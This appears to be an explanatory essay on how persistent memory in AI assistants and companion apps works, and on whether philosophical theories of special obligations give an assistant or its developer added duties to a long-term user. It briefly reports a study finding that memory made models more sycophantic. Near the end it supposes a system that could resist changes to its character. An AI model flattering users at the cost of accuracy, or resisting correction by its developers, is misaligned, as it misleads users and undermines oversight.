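# How persistent memory and ongoing relationships change an AI assistant's obligations

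## How AI assistants remember users, and what "obligation" means here

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce useful replies. In their first years, these assistants began every conversation with no information about the user. Most now have persistent memory, which means they keep information about a user from one conversation and use it in later ones. Companies also sell companion products designed for friendship, romance or emotional support, and a shared past is much of what customers pay for in these products.

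A shared past changes what people owe each other. Someone who has heard every week for months that a friend is sleeping badly ordinarily owes more of a response than a stranger who hears it once on a train. Whether anything similar holds for software with a record of the same remarks is a newer question, and much of the answer depends on what the software keeps and when it uses it.

### What happens between one conversation and the next

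A language model by itself retains nothing from a chat. Each time the user sends a message, the assistant's software gives the model the conversation so far and standing instructions from the developer (the company that controls the deployed system). The model generates its reply from that text. The amount of text it can take in at once is its context window. Within a single conversation, resending the earlier messages works much like memory, so a user who mentions her sister in the first message can call her "she" in the tenth. When the user opens a new conversation, those messages are no longer in the window.

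A memory system puts some of that text back. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a study of three widely used memory systems, divides the work into three steps. The system first extracts short notes from a conversation. In a later conversation, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant, then inserts them as text into the context window, next to the user's new question. The model "remembers" the user roughly as a substitute doctor knows a patient from reading the chart.

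These systems lose much of what a user says. Bensal and colleagues fed the three systems short synthetic conversations, with at most four turns on each side. On a set of moral dilemmas, the sparest system, Mem0, returned an average of 1.3 notes per conversation, or 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The fullest, Zep, returned an average of 3.8 notes. A stored note may also go unused, because two of the three systems search for notes that match the current question, and a remark about one subject may not match a request about another. The extraction step also appears to be the main reason that memory made the models more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user even when that makes their answers less accurate.

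OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's first memory feature with a small group on 13 February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and dates the full launch to April of that year. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) described the mechanism the day after the test began. The model could send a note to a tool named "bio", and the note then appeared in the context of later conversations. Users could read the list of notes and delete any of them. These notes are called saved memories, and they record discrete facts, such as that the user owns a coffee shop or has a toddler who loves jellyfish. The model wrote them only during a conversation and mostly on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a later account of the feature, compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

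The larger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, whether or not the user had asked it to save anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the feature pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life", in a post that Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reproduced. Paying users had it first, and free users got a lighter version from 3 June 2025. The feature relies on a process that OpenAI calls dreaming, in which software goes over many conversations in the background and writes a synthesis of them. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported a rebuilt version in June 2026 that revises its notes over time. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a note that the user went. Such revision matters here because showing that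 a user who sleeps badly used to sleep well takes something closer to a running account than a list of undated facts.

Companion products also keep records of the relationship itself. In February 2026, The New Girl, a small companion app, introduced a panel where users can browse what a character has learned about them. It covers the user's personality, "relationship dynamics", shared history and milestones (The New Girl, 2026). Replika, a companion on the market since 2017, describes its memory as layered, with some memories visible in a tab and a deeper system that draws on patterns from the user's whole conversation history. According to Replika's *Is the chat history infinite*, the user can look back over only four months of chat, while the companion retains what it has learned since the beginning.

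Some companions can also message users first. Nomi users choose their companion's role (friend, romantic partner, mentor or one they invent) and can turn on messages that arrive while they are away, according to *Nomi.AI* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Replika advertises "proactive check-ins" in its app-store listing. A companion with this feature can raise something before the user returns, which an assistant that only replies cannot do. If the companion sends nothing, it is therefore not because it lacked the opportunity.

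### What the main assistants keep by default

By late 2026 most people using general AI assistants had one that could remember them, with Europe a partial exception. Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*. It is on by default for individual accounts, and since August Claude has saved notes by topic during conversations. On paid plans Claude can also search old chats on request. Google first gave Gemini's recall of past chats to subscribers, then began extending it to free users everywhere except Europe, as 9to5Google (2026) reported in February. The feature was on by default when it reached Britain, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. In November Google began showing some users a summary of what Gemini has stored about them, under headings such as background,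 relationships, work and interests (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

BGR reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's saved memories and its use of past chats were both on by default in most of the world but off in the EU. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It looks for context in these sources when that seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all of them for every reply.

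People who want an assistant to start without any memory of them usually have to change a setting or open a temporary or "incognito" chat. However, turning memory off in ChatGPT does not disable what OpenAI describes as limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

The companies differ in how their assistants' memory handles health information. Claude does not store health topics unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The first time it declines to save such a note, it shows the user a notice with the option to change the setting. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from recording health details unprompted, and it warns on its current help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. There are good privacy reasons for leaving health out, but doing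 so also removes much of the information a concerned friend would use to notice that a user is getting worse.

### Two kinds of duty, and who might have them

Philosophers distinguish special obligations from natural duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, a person owes special obligations to particular people, such as friends, relatives or those to whom she has made a promise. She owes natural duties to every person simply as a person. In the entry's example, a drinker at a bar knows that someone has poisoned his neighbour's glass. He has a natural duty to warn her, because anyone with the same knowledge and the same chance to speak would have to warn her too. His knowledge and his seat put him in a position to carry out that duty, but they don't make it a special obligation.

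Someone who has promised to remind a friend, whenever she starts to drink, that she has given up alcohol for Lent has a duty that another guest who knows about Lent does not. The promise is part of the reason the duty exists. Philosophers have long disputed why friendship and other ties create obligations, with or without a promise, and some moral theories deny that the ties themselves do. A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they bring about, can say that people should usually look after their friends because they are well placed to do it. On that view, the tie has no moral weight of its own, and a person should neglect a friend if doing so would do more good overall.

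Memory might simply put an assistant in the position of the drinker at the bar, who knows something that calls for a warning. Or months of conversation might amount to a relationship, or to an implied promise, with obligations of its own. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to keep the knowledge fixed and change the history, which Google's tool for importing memories nearly does. Users paste a prompt into their old assistant, then copy the summary it generates into Gemini. Suppose someone who has confided in another assistant for a year does this. Gemini now has much of the same information but no shared past with her. If the first assistant's obligations came from what it knew, Gemini now has them too, but if they came from the relationship, they don't transfer with the summary.

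The test is not decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that defenders of special obligations still have to explain why a person's "status" should include a past promise but exclude what she happens to know. Among people, a shared past and knowledge of each other usually come together, because nobody learns a friend's history without spending time with them. Software can easily have one without the other, which makes the problem harder to ignore.

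Talk of an assistant's obligations raises three separate questions. The first is how the assistant should behave, which can be answered without assuming that it has duties. A smoke alarm should sound when there is smoke, but if it fails, nobody thinks the alarm has wronged the family, though they may well think the manufacturer has. The second question is what the developer owes, as a company that makes promises, takes money, chooses what the memory system keeps, and can answer for all this in court. The third is whether the assistant itself can owe anything, which depends on what it takes to have duties. A person can be quite unsure about the third question and still hold firm views on the other two.

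What a developer owes its customers can differ from what a good assistant would do. A developer might owe customers fair notice before it withdraws a companion, and no reply from the companion would fulfill that obligation. A good assistant might ask about a user's sleep, but the developer's settings might keep every note about sleep from reaching the model. Any fault would then be in the design, and the model's reply could be faultless given the text it had.

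### Ten weeks

For example, a woman might use an assistant for everyday tasks. In the second week, while getting help with a spreadsheet, she mentions that she has been awake until three most nights. In the fifth, she turns down a recipe because she has mostly stopped bothering with dinner. In the eighth, she asks for a polite message to get out of a friend's birthday and adds that she has stopped keeping up with most of that group anyway. In the tenth, she asks for a short, friendly resignation letter that gives a month's notice and no reasons.

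No single message would alarm a sensible reader. Together, the messages might describe someone sliding into depression, or someone with a miserable job and tiresome friends who has decided to leave both and will be sleeping well by the new year.

Suppose first that her assistant has no memory. In week ten it has only her request for a resignation letter. It could ask whether she is all right, but it would have no more reason to ask her than to ask anyone else who is leaving a job.

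If her assistant has a list of saved facts, the list probably includes her job title and her preference for short emails. Whether it includes anything about sleep depends on the extraction step, and a passing complaint during work on a spreadsheet is a weak cue. A developer that keeps health out of memory by default might have deliberately excluded both the sleep and the dinners. Even if a note about her sleep exists, a search prompted by a resignation letter will tend to return notes about work. If the search does return the sleep note, it may be just "sleeps poorly" with no date, which makes a change over ten weeks look like a fixed trait.

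Her third possible product is a companion that has kept every conversation since she signed up and picked "friend" from a menu. It can message first, so it could have written to her after the birthday she missed. But storing her history doesn't ensure that the system will notice a pattern in it. The model works from whatever the software places in its context window, so some part of the system would have to bring together four remarks from four different weeks and treat them as a possible decline. The developer decides whether any part does this.

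She wants her letter. Does the companion, or the company behind it, have an obligation to ask how she is doing that the assistant without memory does not? If so, the reason might be the information on file, the ten weeks of conversation presented as friendship, or the fact that the company sold her something that, in the words of Replika's store listing, "shows up when it counts". She might also find the question presumptuous from an app she had asked for a letter. The company that built the assistant without memory may owe her less, or it may owe her just as much and have avoided learning about her situation.

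## Why people in ongoing relationships owe each other more than strangers

Most people think they owe their friends and families things they do not owe strangers, but philosophers disagree about why. The disagreement has practical consequences because each theory bases the duty on a different fact, such as a promise, one person's reliance on another, years spent together or mutual affection. If that fact is missing, the theory gives no reason to think the duty exists.

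Suppose Joan and Ruth have had lunch at the same café most Thursdays for six years. Since the spring, Ruth has often cancelled. When she does come, she leaves most of her food, and she no longer complains about her choir, which used to take up half the meal. The waiter has served them throughout and has seen nearly everything Joan has. If Ruth collapsed at the table, he would have to call an ambulance, as anyone would. People would expect more of Joan. They would expect her to notice that Ruth is getting worse, ask about it, and keep ringing if Ruth stops coming. If Joan wanted to end the friendship, they would expect her to do it decently and not just stop turning up.

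### How much more a friend owes

Scheffler (1994), in *Families, Nations and Strangers*, uses the name "associative duties" for what friends, relatives and members of the same group owe each other. He separates them from duties that come from making a promise, wronging someone or receiving a benefit. Suppose Joan has associative duties to Ruth. When people call these duties stronger than duties to strangers, they partly mean that Joan must sacrifice more to help Ruth than to help a stranger. They also mean that Ruth often comes first. If Ruth and a stranger need the same help and Joan can help only one of them, she may have to choose Ruth, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent. Some people also think that Joan could infringe a third person's rights for Ruth's sake when she could not do so for a stranger.

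Duties not to harm can also be stronger between friends or relatives. Many people think that someone who must steer a runaway trolley towards either his brother or a stranger ought to spare his brother. Scheffler adds that close relationships make possible "specially intimate forms of mistreatment". Over the years, Ruth has told Joan things that would be very painful to hear back in an argument. The waiter couldn't hurt Ruth in that way because he doesn't know those things.

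Beyond this, Scheffler finds little agreement about what associative duties require. Knowing that Joan is a friend doesn't settle how many unanswered calls she should make. But the kind of relationship does set some limits. Davis argues that a person's reasons to promote a colleague's work-related interests hold only within the working life they share, and end if the colleague takes another job in the same field. Friendship has much looser limits, so Joan can ask Ruth about her appetite, while Ruth's manager might hesitate to.

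### General duties applied to a friend

Reductionists think friendship creates no separate class of duty. They hold that everything one friend owes another follows from principles that apply to everyone, together with the facts of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the principles they have proposed, including keeping promises, not betraying trust, protecting the vulnerable and showing gratitude.

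Explicit promises explain the least about what friends owe each other, since hardly anyone promises a friend anything as general as care. A reductionist can appeal to tacit promises instead, but the philosopher A. John Simmons holds that a person consents tacitly only if she knows that consent is in question, if it is clear what would count as giving or refusing it and by when, and if she can refuse without serious consequences. Six years of lunches do not meet these conditions. They better fit a looser account, in which a person can take on a commitment through a long series of acts, none of which would commit her by itself. If Joan has always been the one who rings after a missed Thursday, she may have committed herself to go on ringing. She could still decently stop, because people can usually withdraw from an open-ended commitment by giving fair notice. This account is less able to explain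 any duties that arise from Ruth's decline, which neither woman foresaw, unless they took on a general commitment to look out for each other.

When Ruth relies on Joan and Joan would let her down by not acting, Joan has a duty based on trust, even if she promised nothing. If Ruth has stopped telling anyone else how she is because she assumes Joan will ask, Joan betrays her by not asking, even though she never offered to. Joan may end the friendship, but once she has privately decided to leave, she must not let Ruth go on counting on her.

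In 1985 Robert Goodin proposed that special obligations as a whole come from a duty to protect people who are vulnerable to one's actions and choices. Joan should protect Ruth's interests to the extent that those interests depend on what Joan does. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, who rejects reductionism, sets out how such an argument would go for couples. Partners tell each other about their failures, fears and ambitions, and this leaves each of them unusually exposed to harm by the other. Everyone has a duty to take special care with people who are particularly vulnerable, so partners have a duty to take special care with each other. (A related theory, partial entrustment, traces a limited duty of care to being let into part of someone's private life.)

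Under Goodin's principle, Joan should speak up about Ruth's decline if she is the only person who sees Ruth every week, because Ruth's chance of getting help may depend on her. If Ruth lives with an attentive sister, Joan has less to do. Joan should also avoid ending the friendship in a way that leaves Ruth stranded, and this spring would be a bad time to end it. The six years matter only because Ruth came to depend on Joan during them. If she had come to depend on the waiter as much in a month, he would owe her the same.

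The main difficulty with Goodin's theory is that two self-sufficient friends who would cope well without each other still seem to owe each other something. Scheffler objects more broadly to any attempt to derive all associative duties from one principle, and cites Goodin's as an example. He argues that the relationships vary so much that the theorist has to either force some of them to fit or deny that they create duties at all.

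Gratitude is a response to past help. If Ruth sat with Joan through the last illness of Joan's mother, Joan has a reason to look after Ruth now, whether or not anyone else could do it. Welch (2012), in *A Theory of Filial Obligations*, argues that grown children often have extensive obligations to meet their parents' needs because doing so expresses gratitude for what their parents gave them. Among friends, however, gratitude gives lopsided results. If Joan had always been the one who helped, she would owe Ruth very little, and Ruth would owe her a great deal. People also naturally think that a favour can be fully returned, but few think they could finish doing what they owe a friend.

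### The consequentialist's version

Consequentialists are reductionists whose only principle is to do the most good. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that this principle supports most of what people believe about friendship. People are naturally inclined to help those close to them, and if they suppressed that inclination, they would have little from which to develop a wider concern for others. They also come to expect help from their friends, so they are hurt when they don't get it. John Stuart Mill had already observed that few injuries wound people more than being failed in an hour of need by something on which they had "habitually and with full assurance relied". For a consequentialist, then, Ruth's reliance on Joan matters a great deal, because Ruth would suffer if Joan let her down.

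For a consequentialist, the duty to a friend is still derivative, because the friendship itself does not count even as a small reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a consequentialist who can give a friend *x* units of good or a stranger *x* + 1 must choose the stranger, unless the choice also affects the friendship or her own character.

Some consequentialists reply that people caring for their own friends is good in itself, apart from its benefits. But then Joan should be willing to neglect Ruth in order to help two other people look after their friends. Peter Railton gave a more sophisticated reply in 1984. Close friendships do a lot of good, and people who calculated before every kindness could not have them. A good consequentialist will therefore make herself into someone who favours her friends without calculating, even though she will sometimes do slightly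 less good than she could. Richard Arneson has pointed out that, on this view, a person ought to become a friend even though this will dispose her to do wrong now and then. The view is consistent, but it treats loyalty as a forgivable fault, and most people don't think of loyalty that way.

A consequentialist and a non-consequentialist would usually give Joan the same advice, because she knows Ruth, sees her every week, and will probably do more good by asking a question than the waiter would. They disagree when somebody else could help Ruth slightly better. If Ruth's sister is a nurse with time to spare, a consequentialist might tell Joan to ring the sister and spend her Thursdays elsewhere.

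### When the relationship itself creates the duty

Non-reductionists think that Joan owes Ruth something simply because the two are friends, and that this reason doesn't have to come from a general principle. Most philosophers who write on the subject now hold this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The main argument for it is that it matches how people think. Someone who drives across town to sit with a friend is not usually thinking about an implied promise or the sum of human welfare.

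Brogaard offers an argument that relies less on how people describe their motives. In the example, Xander has promised one of his two identical cars to his wife and the other to the contractor renovating his house. Both have essential meetings the next day, about fifty miles away in opposite directions. Then someone steals one of the cars. Xander can excuse himself to the contractor by explaining that he has promised the remaining car to his wife, but he cannot excuse himself to his wife by mentioning the contractor. The promises are the same, so the marriage must explain the difference. The example is good, but the two cases may differ in more than the marriage. Letting down one's wife probably damages more trust than letting down a contractor, and reductionists already take trust into account.

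Scheffler made the best-known positive argument in a 1997 paper. He claims that people have good reason to value some of their relationships for their own sake, and not just for what they get out of them. Part of valuing a relationship this way is seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for the other person. If Joan said that she treasured her friendship with Ruth but saw no reason to respond to Ruth's weight loss, people would doubt that she treasured it. Scheffler concludes that people in such relationships have good reason to see themselves as having special obligations to each other. The relationship must be worth valuing, but nobody need have chosen it or promised anything.

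Scheffler's argument has a gap at the end, because having good reason to see oneself as bound may not be quite the same as being bound. It also needs an account of what a relationship is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counterexample, some neighbours set up a good reading group and declare that everyone on the west side of town is a member. A resident who likes books has reason to value belonging to it, but she does no wrong by staying at home. A defender of Scheffler can answer that being on a list isn't a relationship. Most obviously, the resident has no shared past with the others.

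Shared history is central to Kolodny's theory in *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?* (2010). As Brewer-Davis explains in a critical article, the theory starts with single encounters. If someone helps a traveller on the road, he has reason to be grateful to her. If many different people help him, he owes thanks to each of them and can move on once he has repaid them. If one companion gives him all the same help, their shared history gives him an open-ended reason to care about her. Kolodny calls this connection between single encounters and a shared history "resonance". A long history of encounters calls for a response similar to the one that each encounter calls for, but one that also reflects the importance of having shared the whole history with a particular person.

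The waiter also has a six-year history with Ruth. Their encounters mostly called for courtesy, so on this theory their history calls for a warmer and longer-lasting courtesy. He might reasonably ask whether she has been well. Joan's encounters with Ruth involved confidences and favours, so their history calls for concern that continues after they have returned each other's favours. Joan would therefore have reason to keep in touch through a period when Ruth gives nothing back. Kolodny thinks that hurtful encounters call for resentment from one side and amends from the other, so a long history of abuse does not create a duty of loyalty.

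Brewer-Davis thinks Kolodny leaves the most important step unexplained. A friendship might grow out of weekly coffee breaks, none of which matters much by itself, so it is not obvious why he should start from single encounters. Nor does he explain why having one companion differs so much from having many helpers. She also doubts that he can sort good histories from bad ones as neatly as he wants. Two pirates who rob merchant ships together may also have cared for each other, one nursing his partner through scurvy and the partner carving him a wooden leg in return. She proposes instead that history matters because people who spend time together influence each other. After six years, Joan and Ruth each hold some opinions because of the other. If Brewer-Davis is right, spending time together is not enough unless each person influences the other.

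In *Friendship and reasons of intimacy* (2001), Diane Jeske argues that a person's reasons to care for her friends come from the friendship itself, which needs no further explanation, and not from her own attitudes or any special value in the friend. One objection is that friendships begin by accident, and it is hard to see how an accident could settle whom to pull into a lifeboat. Jeske's examples in *Friendship and the grounds of reasons* (2008) include living next door and sharing a cell in the county lock-up. She replies that every theory makes a person's reasons depend on her position. Even a utilitarian can't tell someone what to do without knowing where she is and whom she can reach. If being near someone can affect what a person has reason to do, Jeske sees no reason to deny that being someone's friend can too.

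Jeske limits these reasons to relationships that people enter voluntarily, according to a review of her book *Rationality and Moral Theory* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. People can enter one without promising anything, as when someone chooses to become a parent. The reviewer objects that her theory treats these reasons as either present or absent, though relationships develop by degrees. It is hard to say whether such reasons exist between a person and her hairdresser, or whether they begin on a first date or with a first kiss. The reviewer also finds it odd that duties between friends should not depend at all on what people need or what makes them happy. Jeske applies the view to family in *Filial Duties* (2016), where she argues that people's most significant obligations to their parents come from intimacy with them, if there is any. By the same reasoning, Joan's special reasons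 would fade if she and Ruth really did grow apart, but while they are still close, those reasons cover how Joan treats Ruth, including how Joan tells her that she wants to leave.

### Whether both people have to care

Brogaard thinks only loving relationships create duties of their own, but she uses "loving" broadly enough to include friendship and family. Two capable adults have a loving relationship when each has a lasting desire to promote the other's interests and to respect the other's deepest values. The desire must be strong, aim at the other's good at least partly for its own sake, and guide the person's plans. Each must also see the other as irreplaceable. This last condition bears on whether people may "trade up" when someone better comes along, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) raises in its entry on friendship. A person who sees Ruth as irreplaceable will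 not drop her for more cheerful company.

Brogaard requires the desire to be mutual because of cases like Lucy and Rick's. Rick is abusive and does not care about Lucy, but she values her life as his partner. Some philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, trace special duties to how people see themselves. Brogaard argues that on Korsgaard's theory, Lucy would owe Rick loyalty and forgiveness, while he would owe her neither. On Brogaard's theory, Lucy has no special duties to Rick because their relationship is not a loving one.

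This is plausible for Lucy. However, the same requirement releases Rick from special duties to her, leaving only the general duties he owes everyone. It would also release someone much less cruel. Suppose Joan had never really cared about Ruth and had kept up the lunches out of habit, while Ruth came to depend on them. Brogaard's theory implies that Joan has no special duty to notice Ruth's decline or to leave gently. A theory based on trust or vulnerability seems to give the better answer here, because it bases Joan's duties on how her conduct has affected Ruth rather than on what Joan felt.

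Brogaard says more about how much a friend needs to know. Stitch helps his friend Lilo with her homework, not realising that she would be better off doing it herself. Brogaard does not want such mistakes to show that he doesn't care about her, so she defines the desire as a wish to promote the friend's interests, whatever they turn out to be. Someone with that wish has a reason to find out what those interests are, so Joan has a reason to ask about the uneaten lunches before she knows that anything is wrong. Brogaard adds that ignorance may prevent a relationship from creating special duties if it carries a foreseeable risk of severe wrong to the other person. This limit is odd because it could free Joan from her duties because she knew too little about Ruth, when the more natural conclusion is that she ought to have known more.

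Asking is also different from taking over. Brogaard gives the example of a father who knows that his son would do best as a lawyer, but the son most wants to farm chickens. In general the father should respect his son's choice, and she allows strong paternalism only in exceptional cases, such as when someone is self-destructive. If Ruth quit the choir because she was bored with it, Joan should let the matter drop.

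### The friend, the friendship or both

Theories that reject reduction still differ over what gives Joan her reason. *Partiality* (Keller 2013) divides the answers into three. On the projects view, Joan's reasons come from Ruth's place in Joan's life and commitments. Few philosophers defend this, because it makes a duty to Ruth depend on facts about Joan. On the relationships view, which covers Scheffler's and Jeske's theories, the reasons come from the friendship or its value. This fits the way people talk ("I have to go, she's my friend"), but it can wrongly emphasize the friendship over Ruth herself. It implies that if Ruth were drowning, Joan's reason to save her would be that the friendship would otherwise end. Jörg Löschke adds that a relationship gives someone a reason for a particular action only when combined with some other fact, such as that the friend needs help.

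Keller defends the individuals view, on which the reasons come from the friend's value as a person. The view rightly emphasizes the friend, but Ruth is no more valuable than anyone else in the café. Keller accepts this and holds that two people's equal value can still bear differently on what someone should do, though his critics ask how that is possible.

One answer is that friendship strengthens reasons people already have. Ruth's distress is a reason for anyone to help her, including the waiter. Because Joan is her friend, that reason is stronger for Joan, and it can be strong enough to become an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a promising way forward, since it treats everyone as equally important and still explains why friends owe each other more. Its defenders have given several different accounts of why friendship has this effect. They also have trouble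 explaining duties that have no weaker counterpart among strangers, such as loyalty, which friends owe each other but nobody has even a slight reason to show everyone.

Of the three things people expect of Joan, noticing Ruth's decline fits the intensifier view best, because anyone who sees a person getting ill has some reason to respond. Ending the friendship decently also fits fairly well, because everyone has some reason not to cause needless hurt. Keeping in touch is more like loyalty, because Joan has no reason, however weak, to keep in touch with everyone in town.

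Keller's work on families offers a different explanation of why people should keep in touch. In *Filial duty*, Keller (2009) gives keeping in touch as an example of something people may owe their parents but not just anyone. He argues elsewhere that parents and children can give each other goods they could not get from any other relationship, and that being the only person who can provide an important good is a reason to provide it. If Ruth can share a six-year-old joke only with Joan, something similar may hold between friends. Keller thinks, though, that duties to friends are lighter and more a matter of choice than duties to parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that many people expect more of friendship and would not think they could set a genuine friend aside so easily.

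### Ties that nobody chose

The voluntarist objection is made on behalf of the person who has the duty. As Scheffler states it, merely belonging to a group or being in a relationship cannot create special duties. A person has them only if she voluntarily took them on. Otherwise, other people could burden her without her agreement.

Families are the hardest case for voluntarists, since nobody chooses their parents or siblings. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, list commitments to parents, which people do not acquire voluntarily, alongside explicit promises and the tacit commitments of friendship. Voluntarists can reply that children take on duties by accepting benefits, though infants do not accept anything in the relevant sense. Voluntarists can also deny that children owe their parents anything special unless they become close by choice, which is roughly Jeske's position.

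Opponents of voluntarism must explain which unchosen ties bind people, since many do not. Ronald Dworkin proposed that members of a group have duties to each other when they regard those duties as special to the group, owed to each member personally, and based on equal concern for every member's well-being. But a racist organisation could meet these conditions. Michael Hardimon proposed instead that people have the duties of a social role if they would accept the role on reflection. But the goodness of the role then seems to explain the duties by itself, and a good reading group would then be able to impose duties on people who never agreed to join.

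Friendship is easier for the voluntarist to explain because people choose their friends, though seldom all at once. Scheffler remarks that becoming someone's friend is very different from joining a club. Joan agreed to a first lunch, then to another, and at some point, without ever agreeing to it, became the only person who would notice if Ruth stopped eating. A strict voluntarist would limit Joan's duties to those she took on through her own conduct. Scheffler thinks ordinary moral opinion is more demanding. On that view, people can cut old ties and form new ones, but they "can never simply wipe the slate clean".

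### What outsiders lose

The distributive objection is that associative duties are unfair to people outside the relationship. Scheffler explains it with three people, A, B and C, who start with equal duties to one another. A and B then join a group that creates associative duties, and C does not. A and B must now put each other first, so C has a weaker claim on each of them than before, though he still owes them as much as he did. A and B already enjoy belonging to the group, and the priority they give each other is a second advantage. C's loss is even harder to justify if they are also richer than he is.

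Defenders of associative duties can reply that people cannot have rewarding relationships without committing themselves to put each other first. Because these relationships are among the best things in human life, people must be free to make such commitments, which give rise to duties. Scheffler objects that this defence shows at most that people in a relationship may favour each other, whereas an associative duty requires them to. He adds that it considers only the benefits to them and ignores the interests of outsiders. He also considers an analogy with promises, which are useful because people can count on them, and friends may need the same assurance. But love often provides enough assurance without any thought of duty, and the benefit of believing in a duty does not show that the duty exists.

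The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different reply, building on W. D. Ross. When Joan becomes Ruth's friend, she takes on new duties to Ruth, but her duties to everyone else stay the same. Nobody loses anything she owed them, unless she was already obliged to do as much good as possible for everybody. This reply works as long as Joan's time with Ruth comes out of her own leisure, but it works less well if she would otherwise have spent that time answering calls on a helpline.

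Scheffler does not try to refute either objection. He thinks that the first rests on the value of freedom and the second on equality, and that most people hold both values while also believing in associative duties. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, dispute his later claim that equality and special responsibilities conflict. Whether or not they do, the distributive objection draws attention to people without friends, who have to rely on strangers if only friends have a duty to notice when someone is getting worse.

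### The facts each theory needs

| Theory | What must be true | What need not be true |
|---|---|---|
| Promise or undertaking | The person committed herself, in words or by a pattern of conduct | That she cares about the other |
| Trust | The other person relies on her | That she promised anything |
| Vulnerability (Goodin) | The other person's interests depend on what she does | That they have a long history or any affection |
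| Gratitude | The other person has benefited her in the past | That the other relies on her now |
| Consequentialism | Helping this person does the most good | That any relationship exists |
| Valuable relationship (Scheffler) | They have a relationship worth valuing for its own sake | That either of them chose it |
| Shared history (Kolodny) | They have a history of encounters that call for responses such as gratitude | That either owes the other a particular favour |
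| Intimacy (Jeske) | They have an intimate relationship that she entered voluntarily | That she promised anything |
| Mutual love (Brogaard) | Each has a lasting desire to promote the other's interests and respect the other's values | That each knows all of the other's interests |
| Individuals view (Keller) | The other is a person of value with whom she has a relationship | That the relationship has value of its own |
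| Intensifier view | Anyone would have some reason to help, and a relationship strengthens it | That the friend matters more than a stranger |

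## Whether the assistant, its developer or neither takes on such obligations

Philosophers developed their theories of friendship for pairs of people, and a companion product meets only some of the conditions. If the woman in the ten-week example has come to confide in her companion, she relies on it, and her mood on a bad evening may depend on its reply. They also have a history of a kind. It is much less clear that the companion cares about her, that she could do it a favour, or that it could keep a promise.

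### Which human grounds a companion can meet

Reliance and vulnerability are the easiest conditions to meet because they are mostly facts about the user. If the woman no longer tells anyone else how she is, she relies on the companion much as Ruth relied on Joan. Her interests also depend on what it does, and under Goodin's principle that is enough to require someone to protect them.

The case for a shared history is weaker. The software has a record of every conversation, but Kolodny's theory needs encounters that call for responses such as gratitude, and the companion may be unable to take part in such encounters. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) assumes that present AI systems are not conscious and that nothing can therefore go well or badly for them. On that assumption, the woman can comfort her companion when it tells her it is sad,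 but she has not helped anyone, and it owes her no thanks. Its developer does benefit from her subscription and her data, but few people think a shop owes its customers the sort of gratitude that Joan might owe Ruth.

Theories that require intimacy or love are even harder to satisfy, because only the user confides and because Brogaard requires each party to want the other's good for its own sake. Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about someone from behaving in a caring way. A nurse washes patients because it is her job, whether or not she cares about them. A companion's kindness depends on its programming and often on a payment, and it may stop if either changes. If developers keep reminding users that the kindness depends on these things, some will be hurt that their friend "doesn't really care about them". Without reminders, users may assume that the companion has their interests at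 heart and tell it more than they otherwise would.

The individuals view and the intensifier view don't require the companion to feel anything. The woman is a person of value, and her distress gives anyone who can act for reasons some reason to help her. All the theories assume that ability, but software may not have it.

### Whether an assistant can owe anything

Earp and colleagues doubt that the assistant takes on such obligations. People in a relationship recognise that they owe each other things, and each can demand what the other owes. They think present AI systems can simulate this recognition but cannot actually recognise a duty and act on it. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) add that users have no way to sanction an assistant. When Joan lets Ruth down, Ruth's disappointment hurts Joan. A user's anger or loss of trust can't hurt an assistant, because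 it has no feelings, so the ordinary ways friends hold each other to their obligations don't work on it.

An assistant's lack of feeling is one of the weaker reasons to doubt that it can have obligations, because people can owe things without feeling anything. A nurse has to turn up for her shift even if the patient bores her, and a duty based on trust doesn't require affection. Simulated care therefore rules out only the theories based on mutual love. The argument also assumes that assistants are not conscious, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge. Manzini and colleagues take no side in the wider debate and consider only assistants that lack consciousness.

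A better reason for doubt is that an assistant has so little control over its own future. A companion may tell a user, "I'll always be here for you," but the developer could shut down the service, or an update could make the companion less kind. The nurse might lose her job too, but while she has it, she decides whether to keep her word. A developer can change even the companion's tendency to keep its word. Even with a rich inner life, someone in that position could hardly make a promise worth relying on.

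So today's AI assistants probably have no obligations of their own, though this would need to be reconsidered for a system that could recognise duties and resist changes to its character. This does not settle how an assistant should behave, since even a smoke alarm, which has no obligations, should sound when there is smoke.

### What the role calls for

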